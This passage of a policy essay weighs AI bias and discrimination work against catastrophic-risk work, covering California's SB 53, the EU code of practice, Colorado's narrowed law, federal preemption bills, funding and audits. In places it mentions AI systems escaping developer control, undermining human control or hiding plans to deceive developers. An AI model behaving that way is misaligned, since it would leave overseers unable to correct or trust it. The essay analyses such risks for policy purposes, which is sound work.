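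Participants did not have to choose between the two dangers when rating them. Someone who gives both a nine out of ten may still have time to write to a politician about only one. The comparison with a control group that read nothing also misses one way distraction might work. If a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about wrongful arrests, its readers don't learn about the arrests. The participants also read a handful of headlines in one sitting, two years before the warnings that prompted Mollick's complaint.

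In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues made people choose between messages to find out what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. Each person answered 15 such questions. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

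The results do not divide neatly into slow and sudden harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality did poorly. People seem to have responded more to harms they could imagine happening to them or their family. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, want campaigners to use worries about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They did not test whether this would work. A campaign about jobs might win better retraining without changing how dangerous models are tested.

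Neither study says much about legislators or funders, who have fixed budgets and hear more from lobbyists and experts than the public does. The record of governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 came a few months after prominent researchers warned of extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI summit the following month, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects close to existential risk. The organisers said that other forums were better suited to problems such as bias. That division of labour is reasonable if the other forums do the work, but in 2025 Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its remit to concentrate on security. Such competition is easiest to see within a single organisation, which has one staff and one list of priorities.

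### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would arise from a "single incident" in which the model does one of three things. According to the law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. If one software error made a model refuse benefits to a million people on the same day, and more than 50 of them died, the law would not count the harm even though it came from a single incident.

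The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a legal but dangerous concentration of power in federal hands. Each year a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) includes risks to fundamental rights and harm to democratic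 processes among these. Signatories therefore cannot ignore structural harms, but they have more freedom to conclude that their models do not pose them.

Campaigners had objected to this ranking while the code was still in draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized the list of selected risks for leaving out discrimination, although the AI Act's preamble names it. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner responsible, argued that a code should not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed. The finished code kept discrimination off the list of four. However, the AI Act also protects against biased software through separate rules for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit.

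Colorado's 2024 act tried to regulate algorithmic discrimination directly. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid such discrimination, assess the effects of their systems, and report to the state's attorney general. The act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and legislators replaced it the following month. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists all three requirements among those legislators removed.

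The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the remaining requirements. A company must tell people when it uses software to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days, and they can ask to have their data corrected and to have a person reconsider the case. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, but companies no longer have to look for bias before anyone complains. An applicant who sees only her own rejection can't tell whether the software rejects people like her more often than others.

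Enforcement may be lenient at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The state has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, who wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted a delay of at least another year.

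California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, considers the other evidence and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law also covers software that guides or assists a decision. This difference could matter a great deal, because people in the University of Washington's hiring experiment usually followed severely biased advice.

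The main American law on AI catastrophes is in force, while the most ambitious state law on AI discrimination was narrowed before it took effect. There is little sign that concern about catastrophes caused the narrowing. EPIC instead describes a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, which the federal Justice Department moved to join, and pressure from the Trump administration against state AI laws in general. People who want either kind of law often face the same opponents. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a report on a leaked document from late 2025, shows the White House attacking both kinds together. The draft order said that SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe, and blamed the California and Colorado laws on the same "fear-based" lobbying.

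### Trading state laws for a federal one

The two kinds of work compete more directly when Congress considers a single national law. A bill can offer new federal rules on catastrophes and, in return, stop states from regulating AI in other ways. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes such a trade. It would bar states for three years from passing new laws aimed at algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing or AI's effects on mental health, while its other provisions would be permanent. General civil rights and consumer laws would still apply to AI.

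In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would, for three years, bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced AI, but says it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, one campaigner said the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return".

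The bill that leaked in October 2026, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, would make a different trade-off. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), states would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosures, incident reports and evaluations for advanced AI. They would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. The bill would override SB 53 but would probably leave Colorado's law on automated decisions in place, because that law regulates how companies use AI.

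The bill would therefore mostly replace state laws about catastrophes with a federal one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. The draft still has blanks where some of the penalties should be, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the bill. A small change in wording could still make it override state laws on discrimination.

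### Money

Both kinds of work have attracted large sums. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, much of it on present harms. In October 2025 a similar coalition, Humanity AI, announced $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as democracy, education and jobs. On the catastrophe side, the British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks, planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research.

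These figures are too patchy to show which kind of work gets more money. They mix pledges with actual spending and single rounds of grants with long programmes, and some projects count as both kinds of work. For example, a method for finding out why a model gives a certain answer might reveal a racial bias or a hidden plan to deceive its developers.

Funding totals would not show whether one kind of work takes money from the other, because that depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose a foundation gives an extra $10 million to research on catastrophes, taking $2 million from its work on discrimination and $8 million from its work on other subjects. Work on discrimination then loses 20 cents for every extra dollar spent on catastrophes. If the $10 million came instead from a new donor who had never considered funding work on discrimination, that work would lose nothing.

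The largest funders of work on slow harms and of work on sudden catastrophes are mostly different organisations, which suggests that neither kind takes much money from the other. The Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which both concentrate on present harms, received major grants in 2023, when warnings about extinction became front-page news. However, foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so a loss of funding might have appeared only later. Competition is more likely within governments, because one department often pays for both kinds of work. A researcher could look for it by checking whether public grants for work on bias fell when those for work on security rose, and whether the same officials made both decisions.

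### When one remedy makes the other danger worse

Even if money were unlimited, a measure against sudden disasters could increase the danger from concentrated power. MacAskill and Assadi give the extreme example of a world government that prevents extinction but entrenches authoritarian control. More ordinary policies raise the same problem.

Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission to train or release a powerful model, and regulators could refuse a company with poor security. But complying would cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. A $20 million licence, for example, would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year and 0.1% of the revenue of one earning $20 billion. Fewer companies might then build the most capable systems, and officials could use their power over licences to reward friends and punish critics.

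Centralised development would go further by putting the most advanced work in one national or international project. With no domestic rivals to race, its staff could spend longer on testing. But they would also control the most capable AI in the country, and Davidson and colleagues fear that a few people in that position could stage a coup.

Governments could also use surveillance meant to stop terrorists against protesters, though that risk depends largely on what they monitor. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) propose that governments monitor when someone uses very large amounts of computing power. Very few people train large models, so this would reveal little about ordinary citizens, although a government could still use it to hold back a rival project.

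Open release has the opposite effects. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. A small firm, a foreign government or an opposition party would no longer need the company's permission. But a terrorist group could remove the safeguards, and the company could never recall the copies. Open release also wouldn't necessarily spread power very far. If everyone has the same model but one company owns half the computers that can run it, that company can still do far more with it than anyone else.

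This example uses invented numbers to show how a funder might weigh these effects. Suppose a licensing system cut the chance of the disaster in Project B from 1% to 0.8%, saving 800,000 life-years, but made the seizure of power in Project C more likely. If the regime would last four years, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of a seizure would cancel the benefit. If it would last 30 years, a rise of less than 0.03 points would be enough. Conversely, if open release raised the chance of disaster by 0.2 points, it would have to cut the chance of a 30-year regime by about 0.03 points to break even. Nobody can estimate such small changes reliably, so it makes more sense to look for versions of each policy with weaker side effects.

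The leaked bill shows how hard that can be. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Officials would have to persuade a federal court, which could at first suspend the model for 45 days. This would make it harder for a president to shut down a company for political reasons, but also harder to stop a dangerous model in time. Hashim reports a critic's complaint that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but not the harm from failing to block it. Requiring the court to consider both would keep the check on officials without favouring release.

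A company could also choose a compromise between secrecy and open release, such as letting rival firms, universities and public watchdogs use its best model on the company's servers, where it could still refuse requests for help with weapons. That would spread the model's benefits more widely, but the company could still cut off anyone's access.

### Measures that help with both

Brauner and Chan argue that slow and sudden harms from AI often have the same causes. Developers do not know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended, and competition encourages them to release systems without enough checks. One of their examples is hospital software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal could do much greater damage.

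Independent audits can find both kinds of problem. Auditors have already uncovered bias in face-recognition software, and Brauner and Chan think they could also catch an AI system that was undermining human control. But auditors mainly find the problems they test for. Suppose an auditor needs 300 hours to learn how a model works, 400 to test whether it helps people make weapons and 400 to test it for discrimination. Two separate audits would take 1,400 hours in total, and a joint audit would take 1,100. With only 1,000 hours, the auditor would still have to cut at least one test short.

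The quality of an audit also depends on the auditor. Under the leaked bill, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim reports that Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor for each company and charging the company a fixed fee.

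Incident reporting gives governments a record of what goes wrong. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include some that fall well short of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control that injures one person. The EU code also requires companies to report serious incidents. But slow harms often produce no single incident to report. To find them, a regulator would need regular figures on whom a system accepts and rejects.

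California exempts the reports from its public records law and will instead publish an anonymous summary each year, starting in 2027. The exemption may protect details that an attacker could use, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to notice if one company has far more incidents than the others.

Whistleblower protection can help expose what a company would rather hide, whether that is a failed safety test or a biased product. SB 53 protects employees of the leading developers, but a California Legislature analysis describes that protection as tied to catastrophic risk. Employees who report illegal discrimination can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. An employee who sees a company gathering dangerous amounts of power may have neither protection, because the company may not be breaking any law or planning anything that fits the definition of a catastrophe. ARI's *Why SB 53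 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that transparency alone is not enough. An employee's warning helps only if some official has the authority to act on it.
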